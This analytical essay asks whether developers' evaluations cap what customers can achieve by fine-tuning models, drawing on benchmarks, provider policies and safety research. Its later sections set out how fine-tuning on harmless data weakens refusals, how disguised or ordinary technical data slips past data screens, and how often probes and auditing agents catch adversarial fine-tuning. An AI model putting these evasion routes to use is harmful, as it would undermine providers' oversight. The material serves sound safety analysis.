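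Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, trained all the weights of eleven open-weight models on invented facts that followed a hidden rule. In one set, places had animal emblems from a fictional novel. Every European place had one animal and every Asian place had another, but the training data never stated the rule. All the models memorised their training facts perfectly, but how well they guessed the emblems of places they hadn't trained on varied greatly across 70 kinds of fact. They did best where a simple linear formula could read the underlying fact, here the continent, from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Guessing an unseen emblem is harder than recognising a reworded question, so the scores aren't comparable with FineTuneBench's. But the models had the same trouble turning memorised facts into usable knowledge,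 even though no service was restricting them.

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025), a study by Google's own researchers, is the closest check on the Gemini failure. It tested nearly 700 LoRA-tuned versions of the same two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. The models learned small sets of facts well from questions and answers. But after training on 259 Wikipedia articles about events of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered only 11% of questions about them correctly. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, and numerical facts were harder to learn than other details. The models were also poor at using their new knowledge in multi-step reasoning.

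These Gemini models could therefore learn facts through an adapter, so something else caused their poor results in FineTuneBench. A likely cause is too little training text. Zhao and colleagues used about 10,000 characters per fact, while a question and answer in FineTuneBench often total 100 characters or fewer. Google's researchers may also have had settings or tools that customers lacked, so a fault in the public service remains possible. A provider would presumably fix such a fault once it noticed, so the fault is a poor basis for a safety claim.

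Customers can write the extra text themselves. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), which studies training without a commercial service, also treats plain fine-tuning on new facts as difficult. It describes adding paraphrases to the training data, for example ten for each new question. A fine-tuning service processes paraphrases like any other lines in the training file. FineTuneBench therefore shows what a customer gets from a plain list of questions, and a skilled customer could probably do better.

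Outside commercial fine-tuning services, updating facts also seems to be harder than adding them. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), which tests visual knowledge, found that replacing facts a model had already learned damaged its general abilities more than teaching it new ones did.

The evidence that restrictions matter is better when the customer wants to teach a model a whole subject. *SIA* (2026) describes a shopping-search model built from the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. When the developers left out continued pretraining, the model's scores on e-commerce tasks fell significantly, and they concluded that instruction tuning alone could not teach the subject in depth. According to *DKL* (2026), a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions, absorbs specialist knowledge better than the finished version. A developer always has its own base model, but few customers of a closed service can train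 one. *BizCompass* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on financial data improved answers to simple knowledge questions but barely helped with more complex tasks.

All this supports the developer's side only when customers want to add knowledge. A customer who can't train a fact into a model can put it in the prompt or let the model look it up. A skill that takes practice is much harder to supply in these ways, and the best-known customer success involved such a skill.

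### The tuned model that led SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a set of real problems from public software projects, which a model must solve by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that untuned GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best open-source scaffold.

A week later, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced a much higher score by a customer. Genie, a programming agent from the start-up Cosine, had solved 43.8% of SWE-bench Verified with a tuned GPT-4o. On the full SWE-bench it solved 30.08%, against a previous record of 19.27%. Its lead on Verified was 10.6 percentage points, or 53 tasks, which is too many to be due to chance. Genie did not get onto the official leaderboard because the organisers had started to ask for each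 model's working, and Cosine feared that this would reveal its training data. Cosine published the finished code changes so that others could check them.

Fine-tuning doesn't explain all 53 tasks. Genie also has its own software, which takes the model through planning a change, finding the relevant code, writing the change and running it. Cosine's *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* puts GPT-4, an older model, at 1.31% on SWE-bench by itself and at 12% to 15% with an agent loop. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judges that this kind of software affects a score on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's own abilities do. Isolating the effect of tuning would require untuned GPT-4o's score inside Genie's software, which Cosine doesn't seem to have published.

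The training data recorded how engineers work, including how they look for information before making a change. Cosine's *Technical Report* explains that most published code works, so the first version of the model had trained on few examples of errors and handled its own mistakes badly. Cosine then had each version attempt the training tasks. When an attempt failed, the company added an example that led from the faulty code to the correct solution, and trained the next version on it. The model's first attempts improved with every round.

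Cosine, however, had more access than ordinary customers. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Is finetuning GPT4o worth it?*, its chief executive, Alistair Pullen, described working closely with OpenAI's fine-tuning team through an experimental access programme. Cosine trained on billions of tokens, where customers usually trained on millions, and it could use larger adapters than the public. Before that, it had worked with models that accepted only 16,000 to 32,000 tokens at a time, too few to hold the code that a typical task required. OpenAI's terms limited Cosine at first, but OpenAI relaxed them because Cosine was a promising customer.

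This result shows that a test based on prompting would have set a poor ceiling. If OpenAI had relied on the 33.2% figure, Cosine would have passed it by ten points within a week. However, that figure came from an untuned model and not from an evaluation run, so the comparison doesn't show that a customer outperformed a developer that had tried its hardest.

General models now score far higher than Genie did. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 first with 97.0% as of September 1, 2026. OpenAI has stopped using the benchmark, partly because of flaws in it (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*). Cosine's advantage was temporary, but it is still evidence against a ceiling on GPT-4o's capability, because such a ceiling would have applied from the day customers could tune the model.

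### Gains from reinforcement fine-tuning

Most published figures for reinforcement fine-tuning come from companies that sell it or have built products with it, and few of these companies give both an untuned baseline and a test set. OpenAI (2025) published a worked example that trains o4-mini on a public set of medical problems. PromptLayer's *OpenAI RL fine-tuning*, a software vendor's blog post, describes what seems to be the same run, in which five epochs raised accuracy by five percentage points over untuned o4-mini. The tuned model used exact medical terms and checked its reasoning before it answered. Part of the gain may come from wording alone, since OpenAI notes in its guide that a model can understand a case and still miss the precise term a medical professional would use.

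Other vendor-reported results are harder to interpret. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* lists several from the launch in 2025. Ambience Healthcare's tuned model scored 12 points above physicians at assigning standard diagnosis codes. That suggests a useful product, but it doesn't show what the tuning added, because the comparison was with physicians rather than untuned o4-mini. Accordance AI reported a 39% improvement in accuracy on tax analysis, but without a starting score. If accuracy began at 40%, it could have risen to 79% or to about 56%, depending on whether 39% means percentage points or a relative increase.

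Jesson's *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* describes an outside test on three public benchmarks, again with untuned o4-mini as the baseline. Jesson wrote it for TensorZero, whose software customers can use to manage fine-tuning jobs. Reinforcement fine-tuning improved o4-mini's extraction of names from text after training on only ten examples. It also improved the model's work in a command-line terminal after two training conversations, while supervised fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 mini worse at that task. Reinforcement fine-tuning lowered o4-mini's performance at customer service. For the terminal task, it cost $168.57, compared with $0.70 for supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

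Two conversations can't have taught o4-mini much. The training more likely brought out an ability the model already had, which a developer could have found by running its own evaluation, without any special data.

Private data can produce much larger gains. *Wnuan* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on one company's internal knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on a test of that knowledge from 52.8% to 80.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 91.5%. Its average on general tests fell from 88.6% to 83.4%, mostly during the supervised stage. The team appears to have controlled the training, so a customer of a restricted service might have gained less from the same data.

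### Why a restricted customer can still win

The ceiling comes from an inequality that compares methods on the same data, so it doesn't apply to a customer with better data. Even a developer with every training method available couldn't have taught Wnuan's model the company's internal knowledge without the company's documents.

Records of how skilled people do a difficult job matter more for a safety case than knowledge of one firm's affairs, which doesn't make a model more capable elsewhere. A model can learn methods from such records and use them on new problems. According to VentureBeat's *Move over Devin*, Cosine spent nearly a year assembling records of this kind for programming. Pullen wrote that the data "essentially doesn't exist" in a usable form, so the company reconstructed engineers' working process from their finished work and other traces.

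Cosine's data set therefore took mainly effort to build, and OpenAI could probably have built something similar. But nobody else can get a hospital's case notes or a security firm's file of unreported software flaws unless the owner agrees to share them.

Customers can also put their expertise into a grader. A patent lawyer may need a day to write a good claim but only a minute to recognise one. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the lawyer only has to turn that judgement into a scoring rule, and the model does the writing. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends the method for tasks on which experts consistently agree and current models struggle. It also advises using scores that rise gradually as answers improve, and watching for shortcuts that earn high scores without real skill. Someone who doesn't know the field would find both difficult, and might reward answers that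 merely sound right. In The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*, the OpenAI researcher Rohan Pandey says start-ups that train specialised agents on rare data are likely to benefit most.

Customers may also have more time to fine-tune a model than a developer testing it before release. Cosine's first Genie model was "a disaster", Pullen told Latent Space, but the company learned from it which early decisions about the data had been wrong. It had time for several more attempts because programming was its whole business, whereas a developer usually has to test several risky domains before a launch date. Customers may also have improved the rest of their system before they train the model. A talk on OpenAI's reinforcement service, summarised by AI Engineer, recommends starting with better prompts, a simpler task and better tools, and fine-tuning only if the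 results still leave room for improvement.

Developers can partly make up for this by hiring experts, buying data and running far more experiments than a start-up can pay for. They can also estimate how much a customer with more data would gain by training on a quarter, a half and all of the developer's own demonstrations. Suppose the scores are 49, 52 and 55. Each doubling adds three points, and if that continued, a customer with four times as many demonstrations of the same quality would reach 61. If the scores were 54, 55 and 55, more demonstrations of the same kind would add little. However, the estimate doesn't cover other kinds of data. A developer with only flawless demonstrations could see its scores level off and still not know how much records of corrected mistakes, such as Cosine's, would have added.

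### The jobs that nobody publishes

Companies seldom announce that a tuning job failed, so the published gains must be well above what a typical customer gets. OpenAI's 2024 announcement presented Cosine as one of two "success stories" from a "handful of trusted partners". The other, Distyl, came first on a benchmark for database queries with 71.83%, less than 1.5 points ahead of the next system, but OpenAI gave no score for untuned GPT-4o. Google's *Announcing new capabilities in Vertex AI Training for large-scale training* (Tahilramani, 2025) reports that Salesforce's tuned Gemini models beat leading models at customer-management tasks, but gives no scores.

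Selection matters less for estimating the ceiling, however, because the ceiling depends only on the best customer. Suppose 1,000 customers each tune a model, and their true gains follow a bell curve with an average of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5. About a third would make their model worse, but the best would be expected to gain about 18 points. A developer who did one evaluation run and got the average gain would fall 16 points short of that. Real developers should do better than the average customer, and gains may not follow a bell curve. Even so, many failed jobs would be only weak evidence that no customer had succeeded.

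On a test of 500 tasks, chance typically moves a score near 40% by about two points in either direction, and the top scorer among many contestants has probably benefited from it. But the largest gains may be secret. Cosine withheld its model's working to protect its methods, and a customer that had trained an unusually good hacking model would have stronger reasons to keep it secret.

### From commercial tasks to dangerous ones

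Dangerous domains differ in how well they meet the conditions that make reinforcement fine-tuning succeed in business. Finding software flaws meets most of them, since a program can often check whether a reported flaw is real, and current models already find some. Laboratory biology is less suitable because an experiment may take weeks and its outcome can depend on the skill of the person doing it. A customer could have a grader score written plans instead of real experiments, but training would then favour plans that look good to the grader, whether or not they would work in the laboratory.

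Some dangerous tasks may also be too hard for reinforcement learning, which works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. The customer would first have to supply demonstrations, and very few people can demonstrate the most dangerous tasks from start to finish, though single steps may be easier to demonstrate.

Cosine's gain contrasts with OpenAI's worst-case run on gpt-oss, where specialised training in hacking added no more than four points. The amount of data may explain the difference. OpenAI's team had a few hundred hacking challenges, while Cosine had billions of tokens recording how engineers work. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o had more to learn from Cosine's demonstrations than gpt-oss had from the challenges, because GPT-4o had probably had little training as an agent. If the second explanation is right, customers will find it harder to repeat Cosine's gain with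 newer models, which have had much more of that training.

The customers best placed to raise a model's score in a risky domain already work in it, such as security firms and drug companies. The ceiling has to cover their models even if they mean well, because a dishonest employee or an intruder could misuse those models. Before release, a developer could invite one or two such firms to contribute data to its evaluation run, so that the measured result reflects at least some of the private data customers might later use.

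## Screening of training data and tuned models

The fourth premise of the ceiling argument is that a provider's checks keep dangerous training data out. Besides screening the data and testing the tuned model, the provider monitors how people use the model and can suspend the customer's account. Most of these checks are for harmful text, which relates more to what a model is willing to do than to what it can do.

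### Checks on the uploaded data

OpenAI screens a file when the customer starts a job with it, rather than at upload. The screen covers test files as well as training files. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without delay. If that means OpenAI doesn't repeat the screen, it may never check an old file with a newer, better classifier.

OpenAI's fine-tuning guides don't give the screen's categories or threshold. A customer's forum post, *Fine-tuning blocked*, quotes a message rejecting a training file because it may have contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", which suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few. The customer had already run the data through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict setting, and it had flagged nothing. The customer also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble. The screen therefore seems to differ from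 the public moderation model, and it may also vary between base models.

Microsoft does name its four categories, but its guide doesn't state how severe the content must be for a job to fail. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed because the screen classed some of the data as violent. Ayala's organisation needed the rejected examples for a classifier it was building. It had permission to change the content filters on its deployed models, but not the training screen. The screen may well have labelled the text correctly, but it couldn't take the purpose into account.

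A screen like this can detect abuse, threats and plain instructions for crimes. It works best against customers who make no effort to hide such material or don't know their files contain it. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) found that checking samples individually is not enough to prevent misuse of a fine-tuning service.

With reinforcement fine-tuning, the training file contains even less of what the model will learn, because the model trains on its own attempts. A harmless list of questions reveals little about how well the model will answer them after training. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that OpenAI's moderation is on by default for this method and suggests that OpenAI might remove it for safety researchers who ask.

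### Tests of the tuned model

OpenAI tests the finished model in 13 categories. One of them, "illicit", covers advice on committing illegal acts, with shoplifting as OpenAI's example. No category is specific to biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI doesn't publish the pass marks, and it advises customers to run their own evaluations.

Customers can't avoid the test by stopping a job early, because OpenAI screens the snapshot it saves when a customer pauses a job. Microsoft does the same (Muralidharan, 2025, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*).

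Microsoft tests tuned models in the same way as its base models, inside a private workspace for each customer, and keeps only the result of whether each model is deployable. This protects customers' privacy but leaves no record of how close each model came to failing. That record would be useful in a safety case, because a cluster of models just under the limit would be a warning.

The tests can also change without notice. In the forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model trained to plan data analyses had passed, but a later run with the same data and settings failed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Any pass rate that a developer cites in a safety case therefore applies to only one version of the test.

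Google discloses much less. Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini describes an optional evaluation of the tuned model, such as for fluency, but doesn't mention screening for harmful data or testing the model for harm before deployment. An older Google Cloud overview also covers only the quality of tuned models. In a November 2025 comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, noted that "safety mitigations are in place" for Google's service and for Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon Bedrock, but didn't describe them. Google may well run checks that it doesn't explain to customers, but an outside reviewer can't give it credit for them without more detail.

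| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen of uploaded data | Yes, no published categories | Yes, four categories | No description |
| Threshold for rejecting data | No published value | No value in its guide | No description |
| Harm test of the tuned model | 13 categories | The same four categories | No description |
| Pass marks for the model | No published values | No values in its guide | No description |
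| Test of skill in risky domains | No description | No description | No description |

### Monitoring and account-level enforcement

Providers can also check requests once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a classifier that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. It can also block a single end user if the customer attaches an identifier to each person's requests.

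OpenAI currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so this monitoring is more relevant to a safety case than the 13 categories are. But the guide describes the classifier only for GPT-5 and later, and the best model that OpenAI's remaining customers can tune is GPT-4.1. OpenAI says it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, but it refers customers to the 13-category test for details. The biology monitoring may therefore not cover any tuned models.

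Google Cloud also runs automated classifiers, and it may store suspicious prompts for up to 90 days to investigate whether a customer has broken its rules. Under an earlier version of the policy, from 2025, the limit was 30 days. Google's staff could ask the customer for an explanation and suspend or close the account if the behaviour continued. Amazon reserves similar powers over customers of Nova Forge.

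For the cyber-permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google Cloud by default exempts customers from human review if they have a Google Cloud Master Agreement instead of the standard online terms. Customers can't tune that model, but if Google applies the same exemption to tuned models, it may cover some of the large firms with the most valuable private data.

Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, and it can catch an intruder who misuses an honest customer's model. Because it begins only after training, it limits how people use a capability but doesn't remove it. It will soon be the main remaining check at OpenAI, because the company will keep running tuned models after it stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

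Less is public about the consequences of failing the earlier checks. In its rejection message, Microsoft tells customers to fix the data and try again, and neither its guide nor OpenAI's mentions a penalty for repeated failures. Either company may privately count rejections. Several rejected files from one account would be a stronger warning sign than a single one.

### Harmless data and weakened refusals

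Even a screen that catches all harmful training data can let through a fine-tuning job that weakens the model's safeguards. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2 Chat. After being fine-tuned on popular data sets that contained nothing harmful, the models answered more harmful requests than before, although the effect was smaller than with harmful data. Training on image data sets gave the same result.

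The brief is now mainly of historical interest, since both models date from 2023. In the later experiment with GPT-4o-mini, tuned models were on average safer than the base model. But the finding still explains why providers test the tuned model as well as the data. Testing can reveal that a model has stopped refusing harmful requests even when its training file was harmless and a classifier had nothing to detect.

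The models later agreed to do specific harmful tasks that the researchers had not trained them on. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and exposed existing behaviour. If so, it had made the models more willing to do these tasks but not more capable of doing them.

### Newer defences

Some recent defences change the training itself so that refusals survive it. *Antibody* (2026) aims to limit the influence of harmful data without making the model worse at the customer's legitimate task, and *Safety Anchor* (2026) has nearly the same goal. A defence that fully achieved this goal would impose no restriction penalty on legitimate training. The customer's model would gain as much skill as it would without the defence and would still refuse harmful requests.

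#### Monitors of internal activity

As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trains a probe on the activations of many tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some harmless and some harmful, so that it would learn signs of harm that different tuned models share.

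They then compared four monitors on seven sets of harmful requests in disguised form. The figures are the lowest and highest shares that each monitor caught:

| Monitor | Share caught |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% to 0.2% |
| A separate frontier model | 45.8% to 100% |
| The tuned model, judging its own input | 87.4% to 99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8% to 100% |

The probe was trained on four of the seven disguises, with different requests, and scored lowest on one of the other three. On models tuned for ordinary purposes, it classified at least 99.6% of requests correctly. Both missed harm and false alarms count as errors in that figure, and the researchers describe the false-alarm rate as low to moderate. Even an error rate of 0.4% would produce 4,000 errors per million requests.

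These are strong results for a monitor that needs little compute, and a provider can use it without the customer's cooperation. However, the researchers didn't test the probe against attackers who knew about it and adapted to it. Because the probe detects harmful requests, it would be unlikely to flag an ordinary technical question sent to a highly skilled model.

#### Auditing agents

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, had an AI agent judge whole fine-tuning jobs before deployment. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training file, question the original and tuned models, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, and adapt that test to anything suspicious it found in the data. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

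The researchers tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight with harmful intent and five without, and audited each one 20 times. The harmful jobs had all passed the existing checks. The detection rate depended heavily on what the auditor could use:

| Auditor's tools | Detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
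| Data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and code | 56.2% |

Using the standard test alone is closest to what providers do with tuned models, and it missed four-fifths of the harmful fine-tuning jobs. Reading the training data first helped because the auditor then knew what to look for in the model.

Auditors with more tools also raised more false alarms. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool detected only 6.2% of the harmful jobs, while the one with data, questions and the adapted test detected 45.3%. Some false alarms occurred because the auditor noticed that harmless training had slightly weakened a model's refusals. Egler and colleagues point out that a sufficiently strong auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model.

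Averaging out the auditor's inconsistency was more promising. The researchers ran ten audits of a job, in which the auditor could only inspect the training data and question the models, and had another agent review the results. This raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%.

The false-alarm rates come from only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so 1% means one false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The researchers also set the cut-off score using the same audits. They don't consider the auditor ready for production, since attackers could still often evade it. A stronger model from 2026 might do better in the same role.

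### False alarms when harmful jobs are rare

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but almost all fine-tuning jobs are probably harmless. Take an invented provider that runs 100,000 jobs a year, 20 of them harmful. Its screen detects 90% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- harmful jobs flagged: 0.90 × 20 = 18
- harmless jobs flagged: 0.01 × 99,980 ≈ 1,000

Only 18 of about 1,018 flags, or 1.8%, point to a harmful job. The same invented provider would get these results with other screens, including two settings of the auditing agent:

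| Screen | Harmful jobs flagged | Harmless jobs flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Auditing agent, 56.2% and 1% | 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Auditing agent, 60.1% and 5% | 12 | 4,999 | 0.2% |

The screen is still useful because it reduces 100,000 jobs to about 1,000, and harmful jobs are almost 90 times as common among those as among all jobs. If each flag took an hour to review, one reviewer would need about half a working year to check them all, which a large company can afford. Automatic rejection would be harder to defend, because about 55 honest customers would have a job rejected for every harmful job stopped. The looser cut-off in the last row of the table finds one more harmful job but adds 4,000 false alarms.

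The first screen misses two of the 20 harmful jobs. Stopping the other 18 is a large improvement in preventing misuse, but a limit on capability gains has to hold for every customer, and one of the two missed jobs might have the best data.

### Technical data with good and bad uses

The 90% detection rate also depends on harmful jobs looking different from harmless ones. In chemistry, biology and security they often won't. A security firm's records might pair faulty code with explanations of what is wrong. A model trained on them could help the firm's clients repair their software, or help a thief find a way in. The training text is the same in both cases, and it contains no violence, hatred, sexual content or self-harm.

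If the 20 harmful jobs in the invented example all used ordinary technical data and the screen couldn't tell them apart from the rest, it would flag them at the same 1% rate as everything else and catch, on average, 0.2 of the 20.

Providers treat technical data as normal business. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a worked example in which the customer tunes GPT-4.1 to summarise biomedical research articles. Researchers who build defences make the same assumption. Egler and colleagues included a model tuned on protein data among their five harmless jobs, and *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* counts protein data as an ordinary use. That label is right for nearly every customer with such data, but a defence could therefore get a perfect score in either study while letting through a large gain in biological skill.

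A provider could screen by subject instead and reject all training data on, say, virology or software flaws. A classifier can recognise a subject much more easily than a purpose. This would hurt drug companies and security firms, which are among the customers with the most to gain from tuning. The provider could make exceptions for approved customers, but the protection would then come from checking who they are rather than from screening their data.

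A subject filter would also miss gains that carry over from other fields, as happened in the experiment on writing research plans. Skills such as careful planning and recovering from mistakes are useful in dangerous projects too, and a customer can teach a model these skills with data that no reasonable filter would block.

### Screening and the ceiling

Screening supports the ceiling only if it removes the data that would most improve a model's capability in the risky domain. In the invented example from the start, the developer measured a score of 55, and the best unrestricted training on customers' data would reach 68. Suppose the 68 comes from a security firm's ordinary records, while an openly malicious data set would reach 62. The provider's filter rightly blocks the malicious set but passes the firm's records, so the best result is still 68 and the elicitation shortfall is still 13.

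So premise 4 is weak for the data that matters most to the argument. Screening can reduce misuse by stopping careless offenders, catching accidental damage to a model's refusals and making determined attackers work harder, but it cannot support a capability ceiling on its own.

A test of skill would be more relevant. The provider hosts the tuned model and, if it did a serious evaluation run, already has a test for the risky domain. It could give that test to every tuned model, or to those trained on technical data, and see directly whether any scored higher than the developer's own result.

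Such a test would underestimate some models, because the provider wouldn't have the customer's prompts and tools. It would also flag honest security firms, whose models ought to be good at finding flaws, so the provider would need a rule for handling flagged models, which might require extra monitoring or approval before deployment. A provider that kept the scores would still have evidence about its actual customers, whereas passing the current harm tests shows only that a model's answers were acceptable.

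## Gains obtained outside the restricted service

A provider that gave every tuned model a skill test would still learn nothing about the models its customers train elsewhere. Premise 5 of the ceiling argument is that customers can't get the same gains that way. How much this premise matters depends on which of two claims the developer wants to make:

- No customer will make this closed model more capable in the risky domain than the developer measured.
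- No customer will obtain more of that capability than the developer measured, from any model.

The claim about this closed model is that customers can't get a better result through the fine-tuning service than the developer measured. The claim about any model also requires that they can't get a better result with any other model. The service's terms can lower the best result customers can get through it, but they don't affect results with other models.

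If hypothetical scores were E = 55, R = 60 and O = 58, and the provider tightened its terms until R fell to 52, the claim about the closed model would become true. But a customer could still reach 58 with another model, so the tighter terms would lower the best available result by only two points.

A developer whose safety case covers only its own model doesn't need premise 5, but would then have to give up the argument's original conclusion, which applies to any model.

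### Services for training open-weight models

The main alternative is to train an open-weight model, which no longer requires customers to have their own hardware. Thinking Machines has sold a training service called Tinker since October 2025. Tinker trains adapters, which often matched full fine-tuning in the company's experiments. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), customers write the training program, including the formula that defines a good result. The program can have the model write responses, calculate how the adapter's weights should change, apply the change and save the model. Customers can combine these steps as they like, so they can use any standard method or invent a new one.

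Tinker's published recipes include one developed at MIT, in which expert demonstrations guide a model as it learns from its own responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, scored 42.9% on a test of tool use before training, 63.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% with the MIT method. A customer whose provider offered only supervised fine-tuning would have missed the additional 7.4 points from the MIT method. Control over the training algorithm can therefore raise the final score as well as save computing power, at least for a small, older model.

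Tinker started with 14 models from the Qwen and Llama families. It has since added more than 20, including Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models and Thinking Machines' own Inkling. The current models have between 4 billion and 1 trillion weights, and customers could train several of them on the day they came out. In April 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* also included base versions of some models.

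Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* explains that the service trains adapters and doesn't offer full fine-tuning. This is its one large technical limit, but customers can download the trained weights and continue training elsewhere.

Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI, sells a similar service that accepts training programs written for Tinker. Its *Together Post-Training* promises customers control over the data, rewards and training formula, and lets the model practise with the customers' own tools. Customers can update all the weights of some models, and they can download the trained model. The company charges by the minute for the processors a customer reserves.

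Together AI also has a simpler service in which it runs the training program itself, with limits much like those of the closed providers. It sets a maximum number of epochs and a permitted range of learning rates for each model, and limits the adapter's rank. The models it has added include its versions of Qwen 3.5-397B and Kimi K2.5. Customers can train the largest models of this kind only with adapters.

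Customers can start a fine-tuning job from the result of an earlier one. Google's instructions for Gemini are unclear about what then happens to the adapter. Together AI says its service keeps training the same adapter if the settings match and usually merges it into the model if they differ. Merging allows the combined changes from several jobs to exceed the rank limit on a single adapter.

None of these limits applies to a customer who downloads the weights and rents hardware. Other companies also compete to remove them. Fireworks AI, for example, offers full fine-tuning and lets customers write their own training program.

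### Rules on use

Open-weight services do restrict what customers may do. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) bans unlawful and harmful uses in general terms and requires customers to follow the licence of each model they train. The company reserves the right to monitor customers but accepts no obligation to do so. It can suspend an account for breaking the rules, but the terms don't require it to screen training data or test tuned models.

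Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the weights of the company's own models, is more specific. It bans help with mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the creation of malicious code. Together AI's terms also ban weapons development and malware, according to *Acceptable Use Policy Restrictions*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

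Such bans may deter an established company, and they give the provider grounds to close an account, but they don't limit what a model can learn. A security firm that trained a model on its own records of software flaws, to help clients fix them, would probably break none of these rules, and its model could still exceed the level of capability that the developer of a closed model had measured. After the firm downloads the weights, the provider can't see how anyone uses them.

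### How far open-weight models trail

Customers who leave a closed service usually have to start from a weaker model. From January to the end of May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI measurement found a gap of three months and about 7 points.

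The gap is wider in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on October 16, 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months.

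If these gaps persist, a claim that customers can't obtain a hacking capability from any model would not stay true for long. Open-weight models would match today's best closed model, before any tuning, in about half a year. The claim would stay true longer only if the developer's evaluation run had raised the closed model's score well above its untuned level.

The gap is also between open-weight models and the best closed models, which customers mostly can't tune. GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, so even with a lag of seven months it matches the best closed models of late 2025 or later. Customers who switch to GLM-5.3 from GPT-4.1 at OpenAI (April 2025) or GPT-5 at Microsoft (August 2025) probably start from a model that is better at hacking. Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more recent, so Google's customers may have less to gain from switching.

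### When the weaker model wins

A customer who has to start from a weaker open-weight model may still get better results if training improves it more than the restricted service would improve a stronger model. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* gives examples of companies that gained 10 to 30 percentage points on well-defined tasks by training specialised models. These were presumably successful projects, but they give an idea of the scale.

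The scores below are invented. The same customer uses the same data to train a closed model through a restricted service and an open-weight model without restrictions.

| | Recognising one type of software flaw | A long hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, untuned | 60 | 60 |
| Closed model, restricted tuning | 66 | 64 |
| Open-weight model, untuned | 52 | 40 |
| Open-weight model, unrestricted tuning | 70 | 52 |
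| Developer's evaluation run on the closed model | 68 | 66 |

The open-weight model overtakes the closed one if it gains more by a margin larger than the initial gap. In recognising flaws, it starts 8 points behind but gains 18 points to the closed model's 6, so it finishes 4 points ahead. In the long exercise, it starts 20 points behind and gains only 8 more than the closed model, so it remains 12 points behind.

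The closed model stays below its ceiling on both tasks, scoring 66 against a ceiling of 68 on one and 64 against a ceiling of 66 on the other. But the customer who wants to recognise software flaws can reach 70 with the open-weight model, so the developer can't claim that nobody will exceed 68.

In the example, the closed model has a larger lead in the long exercise because general skills matter more there, but this lead may not last. Suppose a new open-weight model scores 55 on the long exercise six months later, and the customer's data still adds 12 points. The result is 67, one point above the developer's measurement, although the closed model and its service haven't changed.

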